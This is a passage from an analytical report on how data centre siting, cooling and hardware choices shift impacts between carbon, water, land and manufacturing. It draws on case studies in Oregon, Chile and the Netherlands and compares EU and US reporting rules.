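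Cleaner electricity also weakens the argument for replacing servers early. If a new server does the same work with half the electricity, and the old one could have run for another three years, the replacement saves 36 tonnes of emissions on Grid B, five times the emissions from making the new server. On Grid A, it saves 1.3 tonnes, while making the server emits 7.1. An operator that moves to a clean grid and keeps its old replacement schedule would therefore add more emissions at the factory than it saves in operation.

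Moving to a cleaner grid shifts environmental burden to manufacturing only if the operator buys more hardware, such as the spare machines that job shifting requires. Morand and colleagues cite work suggesting that the search for low-carbon grids could also shorten the life of data centre buildings and so require more construction.

The remaining impacts occur elsewhere. Chip factories are concentrated in East and Southeast Asia and use a great deal of water, including in regions with recurring droughts, such as Taiwan. The copper is mined in other regions. A company that reports a very low footprint for a Nordic data centre may have most of its remaining impact in these places, and choosing a different site for the building would not reduce it.

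### Newer chips

The A100 is six years old, and newer cards have larger footprints. Morand and colleagues modelled Nvidia's workstation cards released since 2013 and found that manufacturing emissions rose from about 50 kg to about 200 kg per card as chips got larger and memory increased. They estimate that producing the AI cards Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted 698,000 tonnes (range 430,000 to 1,074,000). That is about 0.4% of the 189 million tonnes that Aczel and colleagues attribute to data centres' electricity in 2025. The comparison leaves out servers, buildings and other chip makers, but it suggests that manufacturing is still a small part of the industry's carbon emissions while most grids use fossil fuels.

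Morand's carbon total for the H100, 225 kg, looks close to Nvidia's 164 kg, but the components agree much less well. Morand's model assigns 176 kg to memory and 16 kg to the main chip, while Nvidia reports 68 kg and 42 kg, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. The model's carbon factor for the main chip comes from Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017, which used older technology than the H100.

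Metal depletion per card also stays roughly flat over the decade in the model, because the model uses the same circuit board, heatsink and casing for every card, and these parts cause nearly all the depletion. Lees-Perasso and colleagues tested real samples of Nvidia's newer GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU. Manufacturing it depletes more than four times as much metal as manufacturing the A100, mostly because of its connectors, but causes less than half the cancer toxicity.

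The GH200's carbon footprint before use is 318 kg, well above the range of 60 to 150 kg in the summary of ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the increase comes from the added processor and its memory. Without them, manufacturing the GH200 emits about 164 kg, compared with 126 kg for the A100.

Newer chips are also faster. Based on the figures in *Measured from the feed*, making a B200 with its share of a server emits 49% more carbon than making an H100, but the B200's peak speed is 2.3 times as high, so manufacturing carbon per unit of peak speed falls by about a third. Total manufacturing emissions can still rise if companies buy enough more chips, and Nvidia's AI card sales rose from about 200,000 a quarter in early 2022 to more than a million by the end of 2024.

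Morand and colleagues left the B200 and its successor, the B300, out of their dataset because they could not find the size of the chips. Even for the A100, Falk and colleagues found that using a different database changed their carbon estimate for the main chip by around 50%. They measured the quantities of material precisely by taking the hardware apart, but could not determine from this how much energy a factory in Taiwan used.

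### Microsoft's comparison of cooling systems

Husam Alissa and colleagues at Microsoft published a life cycle assessment of four cooling systems in *Nature* in 2025, covering chips, servers, buildings and the grid as well as cooling equipment. The systems differ in how they remove heat from the chips, whereas the Michigan model compared ways of removing heat from the building. The baseline is air cooling. The second system pumps coolant through cold plates, which are flat containers on top of the chips. In one-phase immersion, servers sit in a tank of circulating fluid. In two-phase immersion, the fluid boils at a low temperature, and the vapour condenses and runs back into the tank.

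According to Microsoft's account of the study, the three liquid cooling systems reduce life cycle greenhouse gas emissions by 15–21%, energy demand by 15–20% and water consumption by 31–52% compared with air cooling. The water figure includes water used by power plants and component factories. Cold plates did about as well as immersion, which surprised the team. Switching from air cooling to any of the three systems therefore involves no trade-off between carbon and water.

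Two-phase immersion cooling may shift the environmental burden to chemical pollution, which carbon, energy and water totals do not include. Its fluids are polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which regulators in the European Union and the United States are scrutinising.

Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable electricity cut emissions by 85–90% with every cooling system. If an air-cooled data centre emits 100 units of carbon on a typical grid, switching to liquid cooling saves 15 to 21 units, while switching to renewable power leaves only 10 to 15. Better cooling can therefore save only a few units of carbon at a renewable site, where saving water is the stronger reason to choose it.

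These percentages may not apply to AI. The study modelled general-purpose processors, and Microsoft was still working on a follow-up for AI chips when it published its account. *Toxicological and environmental evaluation of the two-phase immersion cooling fluid HFO-153-10mczz-E* puts the practical limit of air cooling at about 50 kW per rack. Many AI racks exceed that limit, so air cooling is not practical for them and the savings compared with it are hypothetical.

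Microsoft had an interest in the result, since it was already installing cold plates, but it released the method so that other companies can enter their own data. Some suppliers declined to share manufacturing data, so the team used formulas to estimate the missing values.

Assessments written by companies can also use better data. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), Google's assessment of its own AI chips, draws on factory information that outsiders rarely see, but it counts only greenhouse gases. So does Nvidia's report on the H100, which Falk and colleagues describe as too opaque to reproduce. In the A100 study, generic data already worked well for greenhouse gases but less well for metals and toxicity. To assess those, independent researchers still depend on taking broken cards apart.

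## Records from built and proposed data centres

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that compare possible sites. Records from real sites are patchier, but maps, water bills, permits and court rulings show where companies chose to build, how much water they took and who agreed to it.

### What a map of 9,347 sites shows

*A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas* (Rosa and Sangiorgio, 2026) summarises their team's survey of 9,347 data centres worldwide, published in *Environmental Science & Technology*. For each site and month, the team compared the renewable water available with the water people consume. Consumption exceeds availability for at least one month a year at 25% of the sites, for five months or more at 15%, and for nine months or more at 6%. Stored water can cover a short gap, but a five-month gap usually means drawing down groundwater and rivers.

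Climate change could raise the share of data centres in water-stressed areas from 25% to a third as soon as the 2040s. Most of the newly affected sites would be in the United States, while the UK and Germany would see little change, according to Nield (2026), in *One-Quarter of Data Centers Are Located in Water-Stressed Areas, Study Shows*.

The map shows conditions around the sites, not how much water they use. An air-cooled building in a desert counts as exposed, although it may use almost no water. Counting sites also gives a small server hall in an office block the same weight as a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. This matters because very large "hyperscale" facilities held 48% of data centre capacity in 2025, up from about 20% in 2018, according to the Pacific Institute (2026), a US water research group. The institute also reports that the number, type and location of data centres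 are poorly documented.

The share of sites facing scarcity also depends on how scarcity is defined. Slightly more than a fifth of the US sites on the map face at least one month of scarcity, compared with nearly 75% in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, which probably uses a much lower threshold.

A site map also leaves out the power plants that supply the data centres. The 472 large US data centres that Guidi and Dominici studied use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it for generating electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026).

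Public records fill few of these gaps. Researchers who looked for environmental impact reports on California's data centres found few online, LAist reported. The study that mapped 9,347 sites describes the consequences for other water users as "an open question".

### The Dalles: a clean grid and a small stream

Google opened its first data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. The city has about 16,200 people and stands beside a large federal hydropower dam on the Columbia River. Electricity there is low in carbon when measured by average emission factors, probably around 100 grams per kilowatt-hour or less, based on a rough estimate from the region's power mix.

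The Dalles also looks excellent on water if only the nearest big river is counted. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis comparing a 250-megawatt facility's water withdrawals with the river flow available in a drought. The facility would take 43% of that flow in Phoenix and effectively none in The Dalles, presumably because the Columbia is so large.

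But the city gets roughly 80% of its water from the Dog River, a small mountain stream, and the rest mainly from wells. Oregon declared the area's groundwater "critical" in 1959 after the water table fell rapidly. A nearby aluminium smelter was a heavy user, and levels began to recover only after it closed in 2000. Google bought the smelter's land in 2016 and later transferred part of its water rights to the city.

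In 2021, Google tried to keep its water use in The Dalles, Oregon, confidential, arguing that it was a trade secret. The county's district attorney decided that the figures were public and ordered the city to release them to *The Oregonian*, but the city sued the newspaper instead (Oregon Public Broadcasting, 2021). Google contributed more than $100,000 to the lawsuit (Moss, 2022, *We Now Know How Much Water Google’s Oregon Data Centers Use*). After 13 months the city settled, released ten years of data and agreed to honour future requests (WaterWatch, *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*).

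| Year | Google's water use (million gallons) | Million litres | Share of the city's water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 394 | 12% |
| 2019 | 233 | 883 | – |
| 2020 | 280 | 1,059 | – |
| 2021 | 355 | 1,344 | 29% |
| 2023 | 384 | 1,453 | – |
| 2024 | 434 | 1,644 | about a third |
| 2025 | nearly 550 | about 2,080 | nearly 40% |

The last row comes from The Oregonian's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Google's water use more than quadrupled between 2012 and 2024, while the city's population grew by 12%.

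Google (2023) gives a lower figure for 2021, almost 275 million gallons "consumed", probably because it counts consumption rather than withdrawal. If so, about 77% of the water the city supplied evaporated and the rest was discharged as wastewater. Google compares its figure to the water use of three large cherry farms, or just over half the groundwater that the smelter pumped at its peak. By 2025, the city was supplying Google with about as much water as the smelter had pumped, although much of it came from the river.

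Google uses evaporative cooling there because it takes less electricity than air cooling. It reports that cooling adds 6% to the electricity use of its second campus, against an industry average of 57%. But saving electricity avoids little carbon on a clean grid. Saving 0.1 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of computing avoids about 10 grams of emissions on a grid that emits 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 35 grams on one that emits 350. If gas plants elsewhere in the region supply Google's extra demand, the same saving avoids about 49 grams, which makes the case for using water stronger.

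The Dalles city council approved Google's latest expansion in November 2021. Google agreed to provide $28.5 million worth of wells, tanks and pumps, and the city guaranteed water for two new buildings. *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that a separate agreement cuts the property tax on Google's data centres by 92%. The city's retired public works director objects to describing one deal as given in exchange for the other, but the mayor told the council at the time that the two "were closely related".

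### A dispute over forest land

The Dalles also has the clearest land conflict of the three sites. The city wants Congress to give it 150 acres (about 61 hectares) of the Mount Hood National Forest around its reservoir. It would then raise the dam by about 2040, increasing the reservoir's capacity from 900 to about 3,000 acre-feet (3.7 million cubic metres). By January 2026, a bill to transfer the land had passed the House of Representatives and was before a Senate committee.

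Environmental groups fear that a larger reservoir would take too much water from the Dog River, whose cold water helps threatened salmon and steelhead downstream. The city has to leave only 0.5 cubic feet (14 litres) per second in the river from August to November. If the city owned the land, it would not need the federal environmental review that a project in a national forest normally requires.

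City officials deny that the expansion is for Google, and the evidence is mixed. The city has planned to enlarge the reservoir since 1991. Its 2024 water plan allows for a new industrial user that needs about a million gallons a day, and the retired public works director says this user is not Google. But in 2020 the city told the Forest Service that the reservoir would be adequate for at least another ten years. Google announced its two new buildings in 2021 and paid for studies that found the city needed more water infrastructure. Ehrlich notes in a follow-up article, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026), that the capacity the city now wants is 52% larger than in its 2006 plan.

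The plan predates Google's growth, but population growth of 1,700 people doesn't explain the plan's present size or timing. Even if another company gets the new water, Google's use has taken up capacity that might have delayed the need for a larger reservoir. Residents will also pay for part of the work. In its plan, the city forecasts that residential water rates will rise 99% by 2036.

Building power supplies for data centres can also cause land conflicts. In Northern Virginia, utilities have taken land for transmission lines through eminent domain (compulsory purchase), according to a conservation group quoted in *Data Drain* (Gorey, 2025). In Louisiana, regulators approved three new gas plants for a Meta data centre.

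Gorey also cites Houston Advanced Research Center estimates that powering Texas data centres with gas would take 1,000 times as much water as wind power, but wind would take 42 times as much land as gas. The land ratio probably counts the whole area of wind farms but not of gas fields. Using Lovering and colleagues' medians for the whole area of both, the ratio would be about 6.

### Cerrillos: an overdrawn aquifer and a change of cooling

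In 2019, Google applied to build a $200 million data centre on about 23 hectares in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile. According to a 2024 presentation from the Universidad del Desarrollo, the project required environmental review because of its high-voltage power line.

The original design, which officials approved, used cooling towers fed by three wells on the site. According to the ruling of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), the environmental court in Santiago, Google's local company modelled 30 years of pumping at a maximum of 169 litres per second, or 14.6 million litres a day, and predicted that groundwater levels would fall by 60 centimetres. Chile's water authority had restricted new rights in the aquifer since 2005 and stopped granting them altogether in November 2019. The company did not need new rights because it had moved existing ones to the site.

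On 31 January 2020, the water authority advised that it could not rule out a significant impact from the 60-centimetre drop. The environmental assessment service asked it to clarify. A week later, the authority replied that the owners of the original water rights had never paid the fee for leaving those rights unused. They had presumably been pumping all along and, if so, the data centre would change nothing. A regional commission approved the project on 24 February.

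The authority's second answer resembles the argument for marginal factors, because it counts only what the project adds. This is a sound way to measure a change in the aquifer, but it depends on knowing what would have happened without the project. The authority inferred that from payment records and admitted it had no field data to confirm it.

In February 2022, Google proposed air-cooled chillers instead, which would need no groundwater. The assessment service decided that this change required no new environmental assessment. The municipality and all but one of the residents who had challenged the permit then withdrew.

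The remaining resident, Claudia Fuentes, partly won in February 2024. The court found that the water authority had contradicted itself and relied on hypothetical language. It also held that the review of such a vulnerable aquifer should have considered the worst case, including climate change. Chile had been in drought for more than a decade. The court annulled part of the permit, suspended the rest and ordered a new assessment that could take the change in cooling into account.

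Google abandoned the 2020 permit in September 2024. It told the authorities that it would start again with an air-cooled design, according to heise online's *Potential environmental impact*. The local newspaper La Batalla reported that the mayor of Cerrillos rejected the redesigned project as well.

The better documented figure for the original design's water use is 169 litres per second, though this is a maximum for modelling, not a forecast of average use. Press reports often give 7.6 million litres a day, which Semafor describes as drinking water. But the court's file concerns well water, and Akinade and colleagues give the 7.6 million figure for a different Google project, in Uruguay, which also switched to air cooling after a drought.

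The new design shifts some of the burden to the electricity grid. Fossil fuels supplied more than half of Chile's electricity in 2021, so its average carbon intensity was very roughly 350 grams per kilowatt-hour. In the Michigan model, dry cooling needed about 0.16 kWh of extra electricity for each litre it saved on site. At that rate, saving a litre in Santiago would add about 55 grams of emissions. The Michigan model probably overestimates the extra electricity, so the real figure is likely lower.

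The water saving may well justify the extra emissions. By Shi and Ding's species-loss factors, using an average litre of water causes as much species loss as emitting 4.8 grams of CO2 equivalent. Emitting 55 grams to save a litre therefore reduces species loss overall where water is more than about 11 times as scarce as average. An aquifer closed to new users could easily be that scarce. But the assessment service required no review of the change, so nobody had to make the comparison.

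### Middenmeer: 84 million litres against an estimate of 12 to 20 million

Microsoft runs several data centres at Middenmeer, on reclaimed farmland in the Dutch province of North Holland. They use outside air for cooling and add water only on hot days. Fossil fuels supplied most Dutch electricity in 2021, so its average carbon intensity was probably around 350 grams per kilowatt-hour.

Microsoft and the municipality of Hollands Kroon had estimated that the site would use 12 to 20 million litres of water a year. Data Center Dynamics reported that a regional newspaper, *Noordhollands Dagblad*, found the site had used 84 million litres of drinking water in 2021. Microsoft replied that the total came from the construction phase and that 36 million litres had gone back to the region's supply, so it had consumed 48 million. It expected the finished site to use about 10 million litres a year.

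The explanation does not fit easily with the municipality's breakdown, which attributed 75 million litres to cooling and 9 million to other uses. Microsoft told Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, that the 9 million litres went to staff and facilities such as the canteen and toilets. The temperature exceeded 25°C, the threshold Microsoft gave for using water, on only six days in 2021. If all the cooling water was used on those days, the site used 12.5 million litres a day, nearly as much as the modelled maximum at Cerrillos. Filling and testing cooling equipment in new buildings might account for much of the total and would fit both explanations, but Microsoft has not published figures that would confirm or rule this out.

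For some time, it was unclear who could approve the expansion. The municipality granted permits early in 2021, but the province claimed that the decision was its own. Members of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2021), asked ministers what they would do about the administrative "chaos". In September 2021, the Provincie Noord-Holland (2021) let Microsoft start building one data centre before deciding on the permit.

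In June 2022, a new municipal council called for a pause in data centre building. The national government had imposed a nine-month ban on new hyperscale sites but exempted Hollands Kroon and one other area. Facebook's plan for Zeewolde was also exempt, but the company cancelled it after local protests.

Microsoft has proposed another campus at Middenmeer, covering about 53 hectares of land reserved for hyperscale data centres. Its project page, Microsoft (2026), records the first tree planting there in February. Its newer buildings use no cooling water below 29.4°C, according to Microsoft (2025), so they should need water on fewer days than the older ones.

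### Whether carbon drove the choice of site

None of the three sites offers good evidence that a company chose it to cut carbon emissions.

The Dalles has the cleanest grid, but the dams that supply it also make electricity cheap, so a company interested only in price might have chosen the same place. Cheap land and low taxes are better-documented attractions. ITPro's *Google data centre soaks up a third of Oregon city's water supply* puts the value of Google's tax breaks at up to $260 million. It is therefore unclear whether a carbon-led decision caused the water shortage, although a carbon-led siting model would favour places like The Dalles and could cause the same problem.

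A company trying to reduce its carbon emissions would have had little reason to choose Middenmeer or Cerrillos for the average grid mix. Middenmeer had a supportive municipality and land reserved for very large data centres. The plans for Cerrillos included an underground cable to nearby substations, which suggests that grid access mattered, but the court's ruling does not explain why Google chose the district. Proximity to customers in Santiago may have mattered more.

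The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) similarly attributes clusters of data centres to tax incentives, land prices and cheap, accessible energy. It reports that two-thirds of new US data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress. Companies seem mostly to be leaving both carbon and water out of siting decisions, rather than giving up water to save carbon.

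The clearest burden shift in these records came later, when Google changed the cooling system at Cerrillos in response to residents and a court. The change reduced water use but increased electricity use.

### Whether the volumes are too small to matter

Defenders of data centres point out that the facilities use little water compared with farming and other users. Rosa and Sangiorgio expect data centres worldwide to consume about 1.2 billion cubic metres a year on site by 2030, which is 0.1% of global water consumption and about an eight-hundredth of what irrigation consumes. US data centres consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year on site, while Americans put more than 500 billion on golf courses and over 2 trillion on lawns. The Water Foundation's figure for the data centres' electricity adds 211 billion gallons, bringing their total to a little under half that of golf courses.

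Local figures can support the objection too. The City of Hillsboro, also in Oregon, estimates that about 14 data centres used 1.76% of its water in 2025. They used 111 million gallons, compared with 3.2 billion for all industrial processes and nearly 550 million for Google in The Dalles. In North Holland, all the province's data centres used 0.5% of the drinking water supply in 2021. A minister told the Dutch House of Representatives that the regional water company had assured residents that their supply was safe even in a heatwave.

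A national total does not show how much of one town's supply a data centre takes. Gorey reports that a single Meta data centre in Newton County, Georgia, uses 10% of the county's water, and that developers have asked for permits that would more than double the county's total use. Municipal systems supply 97% of the water that US data centres use, so the burden usually falls on a utility with other customers.

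Annual totals also don't show demand on the peak day, which utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants to meet. Peak-day demand is 1.5 to 2.5 times the daily average for most customers, but 6 to 30 times for data centres. Akinade and colleagues found that peak cooling demand at ten US sites ranges from 0.2% to 134% of the most water the local utility can deliver in a day.

Wierman and Ren estimate that US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030, worth about $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if growth is fast. The Water Foundation projects demand of 60 to 110 billion gallons a year in 2030, which would be only 164 to 301 million gallons a day if spread evenly over the year.

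The Middenmeer site used 75 million litres of cooling water in 2021, less than 0.1% of the province's supply for the year. If it used all of that water on the six hot days, it took about 4% of the province's average daily supply on each of them. Cooling with outside air reduces annual water use, but the remaining demand falls on the days when households and farms also want the most water.

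## What current reporting rules count

Google's water use in The Dalles became public through a lawsuit, and Microsoft's at Middenmeer through a newspaper. Some laws now require operators to report such figures every year. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules. Its database covers individual data centres, but the public can see only national and EU-wide totals. Other rules require AI developers to report energy use and large companies to report carbon emissions.

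### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centre operators to report their energy performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and covers every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. That threshold is low by AI standards, since the hypothetical site in the Michigan model draws 400 times as much. Operators first had to report by September 2024, and must now report by 15 May each year with figures for the previous calendar year.

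For each site, the operator reports:

- **Energy:** total consumption, the part that computing equipment uses and the part from back-up generators
- **Water:** all water that enters the site for data centre functions, and the drinking water within it
- **Renewable energy:** certificates, power purchase agreements and on-site generation
- **Space:** total floor area and the floor area of the computer rooms
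- **Cooling:** waste heat reused, operating temperatures, types of refrigerant and a measure of how hot the local climate was that year
- **Computing:** server and storage capacity, and data traffic

These figures are used to calculate PUE, WUE, the energy reuse factor (the share of energy that leaves the site as useful heat) and the renewable energy factor (renewable energy divided by total energy).

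The water figure measures what a site takes in, and the form has no line for discharges, so nobody could calculate a site's consumption from the database. An operator in Google's position at The Dalles would report all the water the city supplied, not the smaller amount the operator consumed.

Floor area is a poor measure of land use. The regulation adds up the area of every storey, so a four-storey building that covers one hectare counts as four hectares. It leaves out the car park and substation outside.

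The EU reporting form for data centres has no carbon figure. An official could estimate one by multiplying a site's electricity use by the carbon intensity of its grid, because operators also report each site's municipality. Outsiders cannot do this, because the regulation treats figures for individual data centres as confidential commercial information. The public sees the number of reporting sites, their total computing power, energy use and water use, and the average of each ratio, by country and for the whole EU, but not floor area or drinking water.

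Journalists have challenged this secrecy. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the organisation's case before the committee that monitors compliance with a treaty on public access to environmental information.

The published averages also make dry cooling look slightly better, because the regulation weights each site's WUE by its total energy use. Suppose two sites each use 100 gigawatt-hours for computing. One has a PUE of 1.2 and uses a litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, and the other has a PUE of 1.6 and uses no water. Together they use 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, but the published average would be 0.43 because the dry site's higher total energy use gives its WUE of zero more weight.

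### What the first collection found

About 770 data centres reported in the first round, roughly 36% of the more than 2,000 that the rules were thought to cover, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The research institutes AIT and Borderstep and the consultancy EY analysed the results for the Commission in *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). Its annexes assess the quality of the data and list the number of valid data points for each indicator.

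Some member states submitted nothing, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Simon Hinterholzer of Borderstep told the site that some data had needed correction, and that some operators had reported more electricity for their computing equipment than for the whole building. That is physically impossible, so the error is easy to catch. A mistake in a water figure is harder to spot, because a site's WUE can be any value from zero upwards.

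No member state supplied complete information, according to the Irish energy department's summary of the report in the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*. The regulation allowed some of these gaps. In the first round, operators could leave out total energy, water and renewable energy if they had a technical reason and explained it. The Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report, according to its *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*.

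A third of sites reported in the first round, so the averages describe only the operators that responded. Operators with good figures were probably more willing to report, and larger companies may have found reporting easier.

The 87% in the institute's title is the renewable share of energy use at the reporting sites, while renewables supply only around half of the EU's electricity. Data centres may be somewhat more common in countries with clean grids, but most of the gap probably comes from contracts and certificates, which the renewable energy factor counts in full.

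It is unclear whether reporting improved afterwards. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the 770 data centres required to report had done so that year. But 770 is the number that reported in the first round. Participation rose to about 1,000 or more if the official meant half of all eligible sites, but fell to fewer than 400 if the official meant half of those 770.

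### The planned A-to-G label

On 21 September 2026, the European Commission published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each data centre a label like those on refrigerators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Unless either asked for more time, that period ended in late November. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027 and plans to review the scheme by the end of 2028.

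The labels would be public, which would end part of the secrecy around individual sites. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes grades from A to G for two measures, PUE and WUE. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A and one above 1.90 a G. For water, the draft annexes that the European Commission (2026) released in March set these limits, which the July draft kept:

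| Grade | WUE (litres per kWh of computing) |
|---|---|
| A | up to 0.1 |
| B | up to 0.2 |
| C | up to 0.4 |
| D | up to 0.6 |
| E | up to 0.8 |
| F | up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.0 |

The label would also show where the energy comes from, whether the site can help balance the grid and whether its waste heat is ready for reuse. The July draft replaces the separate figure for drinking water with one for fresh water, which includes water from rivers and wells. That matters for projects like Google's original design at Cerrillos, which would have pumped groundwater from its own wells.

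According to the March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), officials chose the label's indicators from those that operators already report. This spares operators extra work, but the label therefore cannot include anything missing from the database, such as water consumption at power plants.

Writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, Peters (2026) objects in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* that one scale for the whole EU ignores geography. Another trade group, DIGITALEUROPE (2026), points to the links between water use, energy efficiency and heat reuse, and considers minimum performance standards premature. The European Commission is nevertheless consulting on such standards until 14 December and plans a proposal for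 the second quarter of 2027, according to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

The point about geography is sound whatever the industry's motives. Take the two invented basins from the section on scarcity weighting, and suppose that each data centre uses one terawatt-hour a year for computing. The site in the wet basin consumes 600 million litres, a WUE of 0.6, and gets a D. The site in the dry basin consumes 100 million litres, a WUE of 0.1, and gets an A, although its scarcity-weighted consumption is nearly seven times as high. (Both WUE figures assume that the sites discharge nothing.)

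### AI models and whole companies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to AI models regardless of where their servers are. Annex XI lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers must provide the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, so the public does not normally see it. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

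The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act mainly concerned other matters, such as deadlines for high-risk systems, and did not change the energy item. The 2026 amendment was based on that proposal, so the item's original wording probably still applies.

An energy figure alone does not show how siting affects carbon emissions and water consumption. A training run that uses 10 gigawatt-hours emits about 4,600 tonnes of CO2 equivalent on Grid B, the invented mix of gas, coal and nuclear power, and 170 tonnes on Grid A, the mix of hydropower, nuclear and wind. With the water factors in Attenni's table, power generation consumes 14 million litres on Grid B and 82 million on Grid A. The developer would document the same 10 gigawatt-hours in both cases.

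The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers more kinds of impact but applies to whole companies. EU lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which removed most of the companies it originally covered. The largest cloud companies are still covered, but many smaller data centre operators are not.

Under the directive's 2023 standards, companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, purchased electricity and supply chains. They also report total water consumption, how much of it occurs in areas at water risk, and the land area of any sites in or near biodiversity-sensitive places. A company may omit most of these figures if it judges the topic immaterial. In December 2025, EFRAG, the EU's adviser on reporting standards, proposed cutting the number of required data points by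 more than half.

Most corporate carbon reports follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard run by two non-profit organisations. Since 2015, it has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, neither of which uses marginal emission factors. The location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the company's own contracts and certificates, so it can be close to zero even on a coal-heavy grid.

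The Protocol's organisers published a draft revision in October 2025. Under the draft, a certificate would count in the market-based figure only if the renewable electricity was generated in the same hour as the company used power, and on a grid that could deliver it to the site. They planned to finish the revision around the end of 2027, so the 2015 rules still apply.

### US state laws

US officials and legislators have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centre water use since January 2025, by a count that Masanet cites. In 2025, California's legislature approved Assembly Bill 93, which would have made operators tell their water supplier how much water they expected to use, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

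A 2025 Minnesota law requires developers whose data centres would use very large volumes of water to have the state's natural resources department evaluate their plans before they apply for a water permit. The evaluation happens before construction, when a developer can still choose another site, whereas EU operators report after a site has opened.

Texas Senate Bill 6, also from 2025, applies to new loads of at least 75 megawatts. Developers must disclose their back-up generators and whether they have requested a grid connection for the same project elsewhere in the state. These details help the grid operator plan, but none of them concerns water, carbon or land.

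California's 2023 climate disclosure law requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions starting in 2026, using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Many smaller data centres may never have to disclose anything. Masanet cites an estimate that individual businesses own around 13,000 midsize data centres in the United States, which consume about as much water on site per unit of computing as larger ones do.

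### Rules and indicators compared

The table sets the main rules against the impacts in this report. A dash means that the rule requires no figure.

| Rule | Carbon | Direct water | Indirect water | Scarcity | Land on site | Land for power | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data centre database | Energy and renewable share only | Water input | – | – | Floor area | – | Capacity only |
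| EU label (2026 drafts) | Energy sources only | WUE grade | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU AI Act | Energy only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU corporate reporting (2023 standards) | Yes | Company total | – | Consumption in areas at water risk | Sites near sensitive nature | – | Carbon only |
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Carbon, in supply chain reports |
| Minnesota's 2025 law | – | Planned use | – | Local supply, case by case | – | – | – |
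| Texas Senate Bill 6 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

No rule in the table requires operators to report indirect water use or land used for power. These are the impacts most likely to rise when an operator moves to a hydropower or wind region. An operator could move from Grid B to Grid A and comply with every rule without reporting either increase.

Current rules cover water scarcity and hardware manufacturing only in part. Companies that report under the EU standards disclose how much water they consume in areas at water risk, but only as a company-wide total, so a reader cannot tell which river or aquifer it came from. The EU database records the servers' computing capacity but nothing about their manufacture. Supply chain carbon reports include purchased servers but omit metal depletion and toxicity, the impacts for which manufacturing matters most.

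### How a shift disappears from a report

A site's water grade can overstate how much water dry cooling saves. In the Michigan comparison, switching from evaporative to dry cooling lowers WUE from about 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour to 0.12, which would raise the site's water grade under the EU drafts from G to B. But power plants consume more water to supply the extra electricity, so total water use falls by less than half.

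The label's PUE grade reflects the dry system's extra electricity use, since a PUE of about 2.3 earns it a G for energy. But the label does not show how much water or carbon that extra electricity entails, or which river supplies the power plants. The hybrid system uses the least electricity, but its WUE of about 1.8 also earns it a G for water. An operator that cares mainly about its water grade so has no reason to choose the hybrid system over ordinary evaporative cooling, although it uses half as much water on site.

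Renewable certificates can hide a much larger gap. In the EU, they are called guarantees of origin, and each certifies that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Owners can sell them separately from the power. Suppose a data centre on Grid B uses one terawatt-hour a year and buys certificates for all of it from existing hydropower dams. Its renewable energy factor becomes 100% and its market-based emissions fall to zero. Its location-based emissions stay at 460,000 tonnes, and the same power plants run as before.

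The certificates also let the buyer claim the dams' low carbon emissions, but no rule in the table requires it to report the 17 billion litres of water that Attenni's factor assigns to the same electricity. An operator could therefore report a hydropower site's carbon and a gas site's water for the same data centre.

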